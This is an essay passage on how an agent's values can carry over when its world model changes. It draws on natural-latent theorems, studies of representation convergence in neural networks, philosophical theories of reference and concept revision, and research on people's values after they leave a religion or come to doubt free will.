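4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's.

Any theory that fully explains why distant chunks of gas behave alike must therefore contain enough information to determine the temperature, however it defines heat. This suggests that de Blanc's classical agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature, could still express that goal after adopting such a theory.

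No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use *X*₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing about it from *X*₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same argument, a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition. A concept that fails this condition may still have a counterpart in some particular new model, but the learner cannot count on this in advance.

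The result also holds when the two conditions are only approximately true. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, the two batches have the same majority, and on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain after seeing the second batch. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most twice as much uncertainty about the first majority, or about 0.12 bits. For comparison, a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty.

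In both examples, the guarantee depends on how the observations are divided. A single coin flip reveals little about the bias, and a single molecule reveals little about the temperature, so Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the observations into suitable parts. Although the theorem proves that a translation exists, they still have to find it.

### When the two models disagree

Step 1 of the proof requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but learners often replace a world model because the new one predicts something different. The four-cell corridor takes three steps to cross and the five-cell corridor takes four, so the theorem does not apply to observations of the whole walk.

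But the two agents do not have to agree about everything. A classical and a quantum physicist can expect the same readings from thermometers at either end of a room while disagreeing about the light that hydrogen gives off. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to make their concepts last. If a theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts will carry over to any later theory that explains how the parts are related.

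But the agreement has to be exact, or close in a stronger sense than a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent has a natural latent that contains all million bits, and the second has one that contains no information.

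The post offers a partial repair in which each agent builds its latent by resampling each observation from the others. The two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel, but they still disagree about which values are likely. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem is not always robust when agreement is approximate, and point to another version, based on Solomonoff induction, that is robust in that case.

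One reader of the tiny-mixtures post doubted that the result was a flaw, since a short report of a decisive experiment can make researchers reorganise a whole field. If so, a learner cannot assume that its value concepts are safe because a surprise is small. In the post's example, fifty bits of evidence would be enough to move one agent to the other's view and remove the million-bit concept.

### Do different networks use the same concepts?

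One reason Wentworth and Lorell think minds share many concepts in practice is that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and whether it supports the hypothesis depends largely on what one means by "similar".

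In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original comparison of image and text models, which used 1,024 image-text pairs to check whether items that are close neighbours in one model are also close neighbours in the other. When they used more data, the overlap collapsed unless they increased the number of neighbours in proportion. They conclude that the models share only coarse structure. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced a finer match.

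Other papers examine whether the trend towards similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrects for the way some similarity measures rise with a network's size. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction substantially weakens the apparent convergence on several measures of overall structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can make the trend disappear, and leaves the question open.

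Networks can also represent a question similarly at first and then diverge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The models were also more similar on problems they all failed (0.897) than on problems they all solved (0.830), so similarity is not a sign that they have found the right concepts.

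The best evidence for shared concepts comes from *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity down into a dictionary of features, only a few of them active at a time. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models from different families. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as four separate dictionaries did. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on four other models left only 10.6% of the variation in OLMo's activity unexplained. That figure excludes any information lost when an adapter first translated OLMo's activity into a shared format.

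These results show that one set of features can describe several networks. They are weaker evidence that networks learn the same features independently, because the researchers trained the dictionaries to be shared. Ognev and colleagues note that most features differ between separately trained dictionaries, even when only the random starting points differ, and they limit their claim to the models they tested. Even with a high average, the one feature that a goal depends on could also be lost.

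Equally good models can provably use different concepts. Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, describe two image models that generate the same distribution of pictures. The first two latent variables control colour and size in one model, but shape and horizontal position in the other. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose colour *C* and size *S* vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (*C* + *S*)/√2 and (*C* − *S*)/√2 also vary independently and follow that bell curve. A model built on these two mixtures fits the pictures just as well, though neither of its concepts is colour or size.

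This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees only that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latents taken together. Colour is the sum of the two mixtures divided by √2. A goal about colour can therefore be translated into the new model, even though a designer who searches that model for a single "colour" feature will not find one.

Aragam and colleagues also show that training data from several environments can rule out such mixtures if each environment shifts a different hidden factor. A model can then learn to vary each factor separately. For example, a learner that has seen one batch of pictures with unusually large objects and another with unusually red ones has a reason to keep size and colour apart. By analogy, a value concept should be easier to find in a new model if the thing it refers to has varied independently in the learner's experience. This is an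 extrapolation, since these studies compare different networks and do not follow one learner through a change of world model.

### Are valued things natural latents?

The worked examples in this research are mostly things like gases, dogs and trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes them for rarely including friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. A reader of *The Plan* doubts that "love" and "humor" would be natural concepts for an AI, because they may depend on how human minds work. A reader of the June post raises a similar doubt even about "chair". Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so a learner with no interest in sitting might never group them together.

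Some things people value fail the redundancy condition. For example, a parent may want a grown-up child who lives abroad to be happy. If the child is good at hiding unhappiness, the parent can't tell from either the child's letters or the photographs whether the child is happy. The theorem then does not guarantee that a new model will preserve the difference between being happy and seeming happy.

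Wentworth's earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem*, centers on that difference. He argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world models. They care about trees and other people rather than patterns of light, and about how things are rather than their own estimates. An AI that learned a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds might conclude that they wanted massacres to stay out of the news. But the latents that people care about may not match anything outside their models. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, those latents correspond to.

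Wentworth gives the extreme example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's world model will predict badly, but a better model contains no ghosts, so the goal would have nothing to apply to.

Even a belief in ghosts can pass the theorem's test, with a worse result. Suppose a widow believes that her husband's ghost visits on certain nights, and that each visit makes the stairs creak and the hall turn cold. In her model, his presence is a natural latent, because she can infer it from either sign alone and it explains why the two occur together. She then learns that an open attic window causes both. "He is here" is a function of the new latent, as the theorem requires, because it has the value "true" exactly when the window is open. A learner that translated her goal of having him visit often in this way would leave the window open every night. Both models predict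 the same creaks and cold, so their predictions give no reason to reject this translation, but it should be rejected because she wanted his company.

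## When a valued thing turns out to be something else, what should inherit its value?

The widow's goal has an exact counterpart in her new model, and she has no reason to want it. Yet many discoveries seem to leave a value unchanged. Someone who loves the warmth of a fire usually still loves it after learning the physics of heat. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky generalizes from such cases. He proposes that if a valued thing X turns out to be composed of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X.

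The name is modelled on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for familiar observations. An astronomer who puts the sun at the centre still has to explain why it appears to rise. By analogy, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold one should still prefer the warm one after learning what heat is.

### Warmth as moving particles

Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake. They would want the world outside them to be warm, much as they want their friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Scientists then propose that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone rejects the theory because picturing moving particles, even fast-moving ones, gives them no pleasant feeling, but the scientists later prove it.

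Someone who values warmth and learns that it is the motion of molecules might despair, concluding that there are only particles, that no particle has a temperature, and that the warmth of bathwater is an illusion that fast molecules produce in the nerves. Yudkowsky recommends concluding instead that valuable things can have parts, and that the bathwater contains as much heat as it ever did. On his account, people are born with a picture of the world in which warmth is simple, and their feelings respond to that picture. They learn about molecules much later, so thinking about molecules doesn't stir the same feelings. They can compensate by imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles.

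This doesn't feel like self-deception in the case of heat, because one can see how the motion of molecules does what heat does. Their collisions carry heat from a hot thing to a cold one, and violent enough shaking breaks the bonds that hold ice together. A sock is easier still, because anyone can see how woven threads make up a sock. Happiness is much harder, because nobody can picture how firing neurons add up to a good mood. Yudkowsky applies the same default to happiness, but the harder it is to see how Y makes up X, the more a person has to rely on others to know that Y doesn't merely accompany X.

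That difference decides the widow's case. Warmth is made of particle motion, but the draughts only caused the signs she took for her husband's company. Arbital also suggests separating the two cases by asking what you would have grown up caring about if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to be upset by it. Someone who had always known what heat is would probably still want a warm house, but the widow would have shut the window if she had always known the draughts came from it.

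### Why this is a choice and not a discovery

Yudkowsky argues that "There is really no such thing as heat" combines a description with a recommendation, though it sounds like a report of what physicists found. The description is that the universe contains no fundamental heat, meaning heat that isn't made of something else, and the recommendation is that only fundamental heat deserves to be valued. Physics supports the description but has no bearing on the recommendation.

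Some philosophers have held an equally strict view about colour. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston quotes Galen Strawson's claim that colour words stand for properties whose whole nature experience can reveal. By that standard, no arrangement of molecules on the surface of a tomato could be its redness. Someone who finds this standard too strict for colour may want to relax it for warmth as well, but no experiment will show that they must.

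The advice to keep valuing heat is also a recommendation, and Arbital presents it as one. Yudkowsky compares three agents. The first is attached to warmth and believes the physics, but can't reconcile the two. The second no longer cares about warmth and doesn't want to care about it again. The third values the motion of particles. The second and third are equally consistent, and neither has any reason to become the other, so the first can't use consistency to choose which of them to become.

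Yudkowsky mainly argues to the confused agent that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This is a good argument against dropping every value whose object has parts, because nearly everything that people value has parts. It is a much weaker argument for keeping a particular value, because a person who stopped caring about warmth could still care about friends and music.

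The advice that one *should* rescue one's values may also be circular. Many people feel that "should" must refer to some basic property of rightness. If the universe contains no such property, the advice relies on a word that itself needs rescuing. Yudkowsky replies that a person can use the confused notion of "should" to adopt a clearer one, and that this step will then count as right under the clearer one. This shows that the position is stable, but someone who has given up on "should" altogether also has a stable position.

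Moral philosophers had already faced the same choice. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, proposes that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by certain principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. If no such principle is valid, every claim that an act is right is strictly false. One response is to accept J. L. Mackie's error theory. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, summarises it as the view that people talk as if their moral judgements described moral properties, although no such properties exist. Another response is to conclude that rightness isn't everything people thought it was, and revise the concept. Smith mentions several competing revisions, including one that makes rightness relative, so deciding to keep the concept wouldn't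 settle how to revise it.

### Give up, substitute or go back

In the heat example, the person starts with a feeling about warmth. Suppose this person had also adopted the theory that heat is a fluid, caloric, and that the fluid is what makes heat good. When the theory fails, Arbital describes three possible responses:

- *Give up.* There is no caloric, so nothing about heat was good.
- *Find the nearest substitute.* Look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that.
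- *Go back.* Drop the theory about caloric, return to the feeling about warmth that came before it, and attach that feeling to whatever warmth really is.

The second response shows that "nearest" is ambiguous. Electricity resembles caloric in flowing through solid bodies as if it were a fluid, while energy resembles it in melting ice and expanding metal. Someone who wanted a warm kitchen has a reason to prefer energy, but that reason comes from the original wish for warmth, not from the theory of caloric.

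Yudkowsky's serious example is the theory that goodness is whatever God commands. A believer who comes to think there is no God could mourn a gap that nothing can fill, or obey the nearest thing to a God they can find. They could also return to the concerns the theory was meant to explain, such as horror at cruelty, and work out how those fit into a world without God. All three are consistent. Yudkowsky expects a confused person to find the third most appealing, because fitting their original feelings to a world without God takes less stretching than fitting the theory to a substitute God.

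A learner can return to an earlier attitude only if it had one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that right action means obeying an all-knowing Hive Queen. When they begin to suspect that she isn't all-knowing, they have no earlier attitude to return to. They might decide to obey queens who know a lot, or try to build one who knows more.

Not every shock calls for going back, either. Alice believes in private property. She then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public atmosphere, and wonders whether anyone can own an atom. Her theory of property didn't rest on a factual mistake about atoms, so she can keep it and say that she owns a changing set of atoms.

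A moral theory that someone reached partly through a mistake is a harder case. Yudkowsky gives arguments on both sides and leaves the question open. People are bad at constructing moral theories, and many of the results are incoherent or cruel, which favours going back to the original feelings. But some of people's most prized convictions are theories, such as the view that all sapient beings should have rights. The belief that God created all souls equal helped turn people against slavery. An abolitionist who lost that belief and undid everything that followed from it might lose the opposition to slavery too.

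One could try each rule and reject any that gave horrifying results. The Arbital page also objects to this, because the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little their descendants would think of a glorious death in battle.

### One word for fires and chillies

The default is simplest to apply when X turns out to be a single Y. Yudkowsky's harder case is a person who has always used "warmth" for something good that fires and chilli peppers share. A fire speeds up the molecules of whatever is near it, but a chilli tastes hot even straight from the refrigerator because it contains capsaicin, a compound that activates a receptor on nerve endings. Temperatures above about 43°C activate the same receptor.

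By default, both things inherit the value. But the discovery might lead the person to care about only one of them, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for deciding. Kuhn thought that incommensurable theories could have no translation manual between them that specifies which expression to substitute for which without changing whether a statement is true. The instruction "for warmth, read particle motion" would be such a manual. Kuhn didn't think the lack of such a manual made the ordinary work of translators impossible, but that work takes judgement.

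Asking what the word "warmth" referred to all along still requires judgement. Philosophers of language have developed several theories of how words refer to things, and what inherits the value of warmth depends on which theory we use.

### Following the samples

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, describe the theory of reference associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. A speaker introduces a word while in causal contact with a sample of something, and other people pick up the word from earlier speakers. The word refers to the kind of thing the sample was, even if everyone who uses it is badly mistaken about that kind. On this theory, people who believed in caloric were already talking about particle motion whenever they talked about heat, which agrees with Yudkowsky's third response.

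Kripke argued, for example, that heat would still be molecular motion even if fast molecules made people feel cold. Letting molecular motion inherit the value of heat suits someone who wanted the world to be warm, but not someone who wanted to feel warm.

Whether chillies count as warm depends on the samples people used to introduce the word "warmth". If they introduced it for fires and only later extended it to chillies, it refers to particle motion, and valuing chillies for their warmth was a mistake. If the samples included both, the word may cover two natures, just as Putnam observed that "jade" covers two different minerals. Or it may refer to whatever the samples have in common, which here seems to be their effect on a receptor. That would be odd for people who wanted the world itself to be warm, since they could satisfy their goal with a drug that acted on their nerves.

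Kuhn also disputed whether such words keep their reference when theories change. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that their reference can change, but that the philosophers who say it changes with theories have not conclusively shown this. If it does change, the samples a word was first applied to may no longer determine what it refers to.

### Fitting the role

David Lewis approached the problem through what people believe about the thing. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he starts by writing a whole theory as a single statement, T[heat], and replacing the name with a variable. For a simple theory of caloric, the result might be:

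T[*x*]: *x* flows from hotter bodies to cooler ones, *x* melts ice, *x* expands metal, and *x* is a fluid.

Anything that makes this true *realizes* the theory. If exactly one thing does, the name refers to that thing. If nothing comes close, as with phlogiston, the name refers to nothing. Most old theories fall in between, and Lewis suggests that the name could then refer to whatever comes nearest, if it comes near enough. To make this precise, one can replace T with a weaker theory T′, which a thing realizes exactly when it nearly realizes T. If T′ requires only three of the four conditions above, the energy of moving particles realizes it.

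Lewis doesn't say how near is near enough, and thinks the boundary is vague. He later wrote in *Reduction of Mind* that one should "satisfice", or apply a name to something that deserves it imperfectly but well enough. He thinks there may be no fact about whether "dephlogisticated air", an eighteenth-century name for oxygen, referred to oxygen or to nothing.

Lewis also changed his mind about what a term refers to when two things fit its role equally well. In 1970 he held that it refers to nothing, but by the time of *Reduction of Mind* he thought it might be better to call the term ambiguous. If fires and chillies fit the role of "warmth" equally well, then nothing inherits warmth's value on the first view, while both do on the second. It is hard to believe that someone should lose all interest in fires and chillies because of a choice between theories of reference.

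### Referring partly to two things

The idea of ambiguous reference came from Hartry Field. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued in 1973 that when Newtonian physicists said "mass", the word partially referred to two quantities that relativity distinguishes. *Proper mass*, *m*₀, is the same at every speed. *Relativistic mass* grows with speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light:

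*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Newtonians believed that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is true of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Field proposed counting an old statement as true if it is true on both readings of "mass", and false if it is false on both.

Suppose an engineer wants to keep a probe's mass below 100 kilograms, where "mass" could mean either proper mass or relativistic mass. If the probe's proper mass is 90 kilograms and it travels at 10 kilometres a second, the two differ by about 50 millionths of a gram, and the probe meets the goal on either reading. At 60% of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 112.5 kilograms, so it meets the goal only if "mass" means proper mass. A goal can therefore refer partly to two things for centuries without causing trouble, as long as the two are nearly equal in the cases people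 encounter.

The theories give four results for the word that covers fires and chillies:

| Theory of reference | What inherits the value of "warmth" |
|---|---|
| Kripke and Putnam, if the first samples were fires | Particle motion only |
| Kripke and Putnam, if the samples included chillies | Two separate things, or the receptor's response to both |
| Lewis in 1970, if both fit the role equally well | Nothing |
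| Field, and Lewis later | Partly each, so a cold dish of chillies neither clearly has the value nor clearly lacks it |

### From a referent to an heir

Bishop and Stich doubt that any theory of reference can settle what exists. Their main example is the dispute about whether beliefs and desires are real. One side assumes that a word refers only to things that fit the theory in which it appears. They argue that the everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong, so "belief" refers to nothing and there are no beliefs. William Lycan accepts that the everyday theory may be badly wrong but prefers a theory of reference like Putnam's, under which "belief" can still refer to some inner state, so there are beliefs.

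Both arguments need a final step from words to things, which is usually left unstated:

Something is an F if and only if "F" refers to it.

This principle seems obvious, and Bishop and Stich don't dispute it. They point out that a relation between words and things counts as reference only if it makes the principle true, and that neither side shows that its favoured relation does. The two relations pick out different things, so at most one of them can make it true. Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating the principle as all there is to say about reference. But then we would have to settle whether particle motion is warmth before we could find out whether "warmth" refers to particle motion.

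Bishop and Stich's objection is about what exists, and deciding what to value takes one more step. Even if everyone agreed that "warmth" had always referred to particle motion, it wouldn't follow that a person who valued warmth should value the motion. If fast molecules felt cold, someone who wanted only the feeling of warmth would want slow ones.

It can also be obvious what should inherit a thing's value even when it is unclear what the old term referred to. Suppose a doctor in the 1780s wanted dephlogisticated air for a patient struggling to breathe. If the doctor then learned modern chemistry, they should want oxygen, because oxygen helps the patient whether the old term referred to it or to nothing.

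Lewis's theory of value is separate from this theory of names. *Dispositional theories of value* defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. On this view, we would look for the heir of "warmth" by having the person imagine winters with fires and meals with chillies, and seeing what they wanted. This is closer to what the doctor needs to know than any fact about a word. The method may still not give a single answer, since Yudkowsky's confused agent could settle into either of two stable states.

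### Improving a concept without changing the subject

Rudolf Carnap treated conceptual change as something people do on purpose, whereas asking what an old word referred to assumes that the answer already exists. In what he called *explication*, people replace a vague concept with a more exact one. *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) requires the new concept to apply to most of the cases in which people used the old one, have exact rules of use, be fruitful in stating general laws, and be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

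Carnap's own examples of explication include replacing "warm" with the exact concept of temperature. This example shows that a good explication can be a poor choice to inherit the original concept's value. On a cool morning, a metal bench and a wooden bench have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat from the body faster. A park keeper who wanted warm benches for visitors and judged them by thermometer would see no reason to choose wood. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness favours concepts that are useful for stating laws, so, like an entrenchment ordering based on explanatory power, it can favour a concept that has little to do with what someone wanted.

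Peter Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Philosophers who work on *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate improvement of concepts, still disagree about when a revised concept is about the same topic as the old one.

Sally Haslanger's work on gender is a well-known test case. In 2000, Haslanger proposed defining "woman" partly by social subordination, so that the concept would help people recognise and fight injustice. Haslanger answered the charge of changing the subject by suggesting that such a revision can be legitimate if the term keeps its central functions. On this definition, a just world would contain female people but no women. Someone who wants women to flourish therefore can't simply attach that wish to the new concept, even if they accept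 the concept for every purpose Haslanger had in mind.

Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), doubts that functions can settle the matter, because many concepts seem to have no function beyond the trivial one of letting people talk about the things they apply to. He argues instead that topics are broad, so people can keep discussing the same topic even when the things a word applies to change.

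If Cappelen is right, the physicist with a thermometer and the visitor on the bench are both still talking about warmth, so staying on topic doesn't help the park keeper choose between them. If Haslanger is right, the choice depends on what the concept was for, but the park keeper and the physicist wanted it for different things. Whether the new concept is still about the same topic matters little for a private goal. It matters more when one person acts on another's words. For example, trustees carrying out the will of someone who left money for warm benches have to be able to say that they followed it.

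### Values that have to meet the unforeseen

All these proposals assume that a value has a definite object and that the learner can detach the value from an old concept and attach it to a new one. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) doubts that human values work this way. A friendship, for example, is spread through a person's habits, memories and patterns of attention. It shows when you notice your friend in a crowded street, or miss them during an activity that is better with them. If someone deleted everything you knew about the friend and left only a feeling of affection, the friendship probably would not survive. Benson-Tilsen allows that this might be less true of a more cleanly designed mind.

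On this view, "rescuing" a value requires transferring many habits and skills to the new object, not just attaching an emotion to a new description. They may not all transfer to the same object.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that values must remain open. Valuing blueberries requires being able to refer to them, which means continuing to track the real thing as investigation reveals more about it, including facts that one's present concepts can't express. The concept of a value is itself "promissory", a starting point that people should expect to revise, so defining it too precisely too soon would be a mistake.

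The main example is a wish to be governed by a parliament. This wish specifies a procedure for deciding on budgets and laws, including on matters nobody has thought of yet, but not what the decisions should be. It therefore doesn't rank possible worlds in advance. A ranking could be worked out afterwards from what the parliament decided, but working it out beforehand might require simulating all the parliament's debates.

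A value also needs this openness to last. If members of parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, the people who do will gain power at parliament's expense, and rules of procedure won't prevent it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that, similarly, a value that can't be extended to new ways of thinking will lose control of the mind to values that can.

These examples give a reason to expect that closed values will lose influence, but they do not show that open values will be transferred to the right things. A parliament could master every new technology and still gradually become something its founders would have hated. In the case of fires and chillies, openness means being willing to reconsider what warmth is, but that does not help us choose between them.

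### Rescue and minimal change

Rescuing a value by default and changing as little as possible are both conservative policies. Changing as little as possible preserves the learner's present beliefs or preferences, whereas rescuing a value preserves the learner's attitude to familiar things, even if the learner must give up most of what it believed about them.

Suppose a learner believes that warmth is good, that warmth is a basic quality with no parts, and that the stove is warm. It then discovers that no such basic qualities exist. It must give up either its belief about what warmth is or its belief that the stove is warm. "Warmth is good" is consistent with the discovery, so a learner that changes its beliefs as little as possible will keep it in either case. If the definition of warmth is more entrenched than the beliefs about which things are warm, the learner will conclude that nothing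 is warm. It could then let the stove go out while truthfully reporting that it values warmth as much as before.

The policies also give different results for caloric. If a learner believes that caloric is what makes heat good, the smallest edit may be to replace caloric with another fluid in that belief. Going back to what the learner cared about before it had the theory means discarding the belief and everything built on it. This changes the learner's present beliefs more, but keeps more of what it cared about then.

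A series of minimal revisions can also end in different places depending on which discovery came first. The order makes no difference under Yudkowsky's test, which is based on what you would have cared about if you had always known the truth. This is an advantage for warmth, which people would probably have liked under any theory of heat, but a drawback for a value that grew out of the mistaken belief. An abolitionist who no longer believes in equal souls might or might not have opposed slavery without ever holding that belief, but has no good reason to let that decide whether to keep opposing it.

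## What happens to people's values when a belief beneath them is given up?

It is partly a question of fact whether abolitionists would still oppose slavery if they stopped believing in equal souls. De Blanc ended his paper by urging researchers to find out how humans reinterpret their values when their ontology changes, since anyone building machines to serve human values may need to know.

People who argue about this online tend to give one of two answers. Some say that humans easily keep their goals when their beliefs change, since physics students don't change their taste in art or lose interest in sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Others reply that it depends on the belief, and that losing faith in an all-powerful creator can greatly change what a person wants.

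Both could be right. The student's goals concern paintings and people, which the student can still think about in everyday terms, whereas someone who fasts to please God has a goal that refers to God. The physics example therefore reveals little about what happens when a new world model removes something a goal refers to. The classroom studies don't help much either, because they measured factual concepts, not goals. More direct evidence comes from people who have left a religion, experiments that weaken belief in free will, and the law of death since the invention of the ventilator.

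### After leaving a religion

Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Residue*, compared people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were. Their first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had left a religion. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, reports that participants rated how helpful they were to others and whether they preferred everyone in a group to do well or to succeed on their own. In all three places, religious people scored highest, those who had left a religion scored in the middle, and those who had never been religious scored lowest. Van Tongeren and colleagues use the term "religious residue" for what seems to remain after people leave a religion.

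A second study, of 1,626 people from the same places, looked at behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey. People who had left a religion gave less money than the religious but more than the never religious. This pattern didn't hold for time, where religious volunteers offered more minutes than both other groups. Young also objects that the researchers first asked everyone about religion, which may have prompted believers and former believers to be generous.

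Researchers in the National Study of Youth and Religion followed one group of American teenagers for about ten years, into their mid-to-late twenties. According to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, those who left a religion valued security, conformity and tradition less than those who stayed, but more than those who had never belonged. The difference in benevolence between leavers and the never religious was not statistically significant. *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) reports that leavers also put more weight than the never religious on self-direction, pleasure and achievement. The residue of religious values was strongest in former evangelicals and seemed to fade the longer people had been away.

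Political views changed differently. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), by Van Tongeren, Sam Hardy and two colleagues, draws on 11,017 people in three countries. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, reports that among 2,071 participants in the same youth study, those who had left a religion were more liberal than those who stayed and did not differ from those who had never belonged, however long ago they had left. In a further sample of 1,857 young people, leaving tended to come before the political change, and politics did not significantly predict leaving. The researchers measured politics with a single broad question, so opinions on particular issues may have changed differently. Still, leaving religion seems to have changed some of a person's values only partly and others completely.

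None of this shows that a value outlived the belief that supported it. A teenager who is a lukewarm believer and moderately attached to tradition is more likely to leave a religion than a devout one, and will score in the middle on tradition both before and after. A survey would record a residue even though the teenager's values had not changed. People's values could also influence whether they are religious. Gayman quotes the sociologist Philip Schwadel on people who join a religion and value security even more than lifelong members do. Schwadel could not tell whether they had learned this from their new religion or had joined because they already valued security.

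Following the same people over time helps with this problem, but only if researchers compare those who leave religion with similar people who stay. Van Tongeren and colleagues' third study used yearly data on 31,604 New Zealanders, collected between 2009 and 2017. In any year, a person was much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop. This alone isn't strong evidence of persistence. If one volunteer in ten quits each year for ordinary reasons, nine in ten volunteers who leave religion will still be volunteering even if leaving has no effect. Researchers need to measure how much more often leavers stop volunteering than similar people who stay religious.

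A later New Zealand analysis comes closer to this by using repeated measurements to estimate what would happen if nobody attended religious services. PsyPost's *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable acts* reports that volunteering would fall only a little, so most of it evidently doesn't depend on going to church. The analysis doesn't show whether volunteering depends on believing in God, because a person can stop attending and still believe.

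The same gap runs through all the surveys, since they sort people by whether they identify with a religion. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away* quotes Van Tongeren on Americans who stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election without necessarily doubting God. Their world model may not have changed at all. Others may have had little to lose. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster on 1,304 American adults, reports that only 20% of those who had left a religion described themselves as having once been deeply committed. (The poster also found no residue in values such as family loyalty and deference. But believers and the never religious didn't differ on these values either, so there was no gap in which a residue could have appeared.)

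People whose values rest most heavily on God may also be the least likely to stop believing, so a survey of people who leave their religion will mostly miss them. For some who do leave, the loss is severe. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, a 2025 interview study, describes teenagers who mourned their old beliefs and feared divine punishment even as they abandoned the religion that had taught them to expect it. One said the idea of going to hell for leaving the church "stuck with me". Old scientific intuitions similarly persist in people who have learned better. The interviews record distress, though, and someone can be distressed at losing a belief and still want the same things afterwards.

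The surveys therefore suggest that general values partly carry over and fade, while political views shift. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of losing the belief itself, because they seldom isolate people who held it firmly and then lost it.

### Doubting free will

Researchers can randomly assign people to read an argument against free will, though they can't randomly assign them to lose their faith. Punishment is a good test because people justify it both as *retribution*, which holds that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and by the good it does, such as deterring crime. Only retribution seems to require that the offender could have done otherwise, so a person who stops believing in free will should lose interest in retribution but still want to deter crime.

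In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) surveyed 244 Americans and found that stronger belief in free will went with more support for retribution (a standardised coefficient of 0.24) but not with more support for punishment that does some good (−0.02). They then gave 46 students one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, only one of which rejected free will, and asked them to sentence a fictional man who had beaten someone to death. Treatment had already made the man harmless, and a longer detention would deter nobody, so further prison time could serve only as retribution. Students who read the passage against free will chose about five years on average, and the others chose about ten.

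In a third study, 88 undergraduates read magazine-style articles that never mentioned free will. Those who read about brain research blamed the man less and gave him a shorter sentence than those who read about nuclear power and headaches. But their stated belief in free will was only marginally lower (*p* = 0.07), so it is less clear that weaker belief caused the difference.

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had reported a more worrying result in 2008. Participants were more willing to cheat on a test after reading arguments against free will, which suggested that honesty might also depend on believing in free will.

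Attempts to repeat these findings have mostly failed. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried the cheating experiments five times, with 162 to 982 participants, and describe their efforts in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* as "largely unsuccessful". In one study from *This Isn’t the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) threatened belief in free will in six ways and found no effect on judgements of blame.

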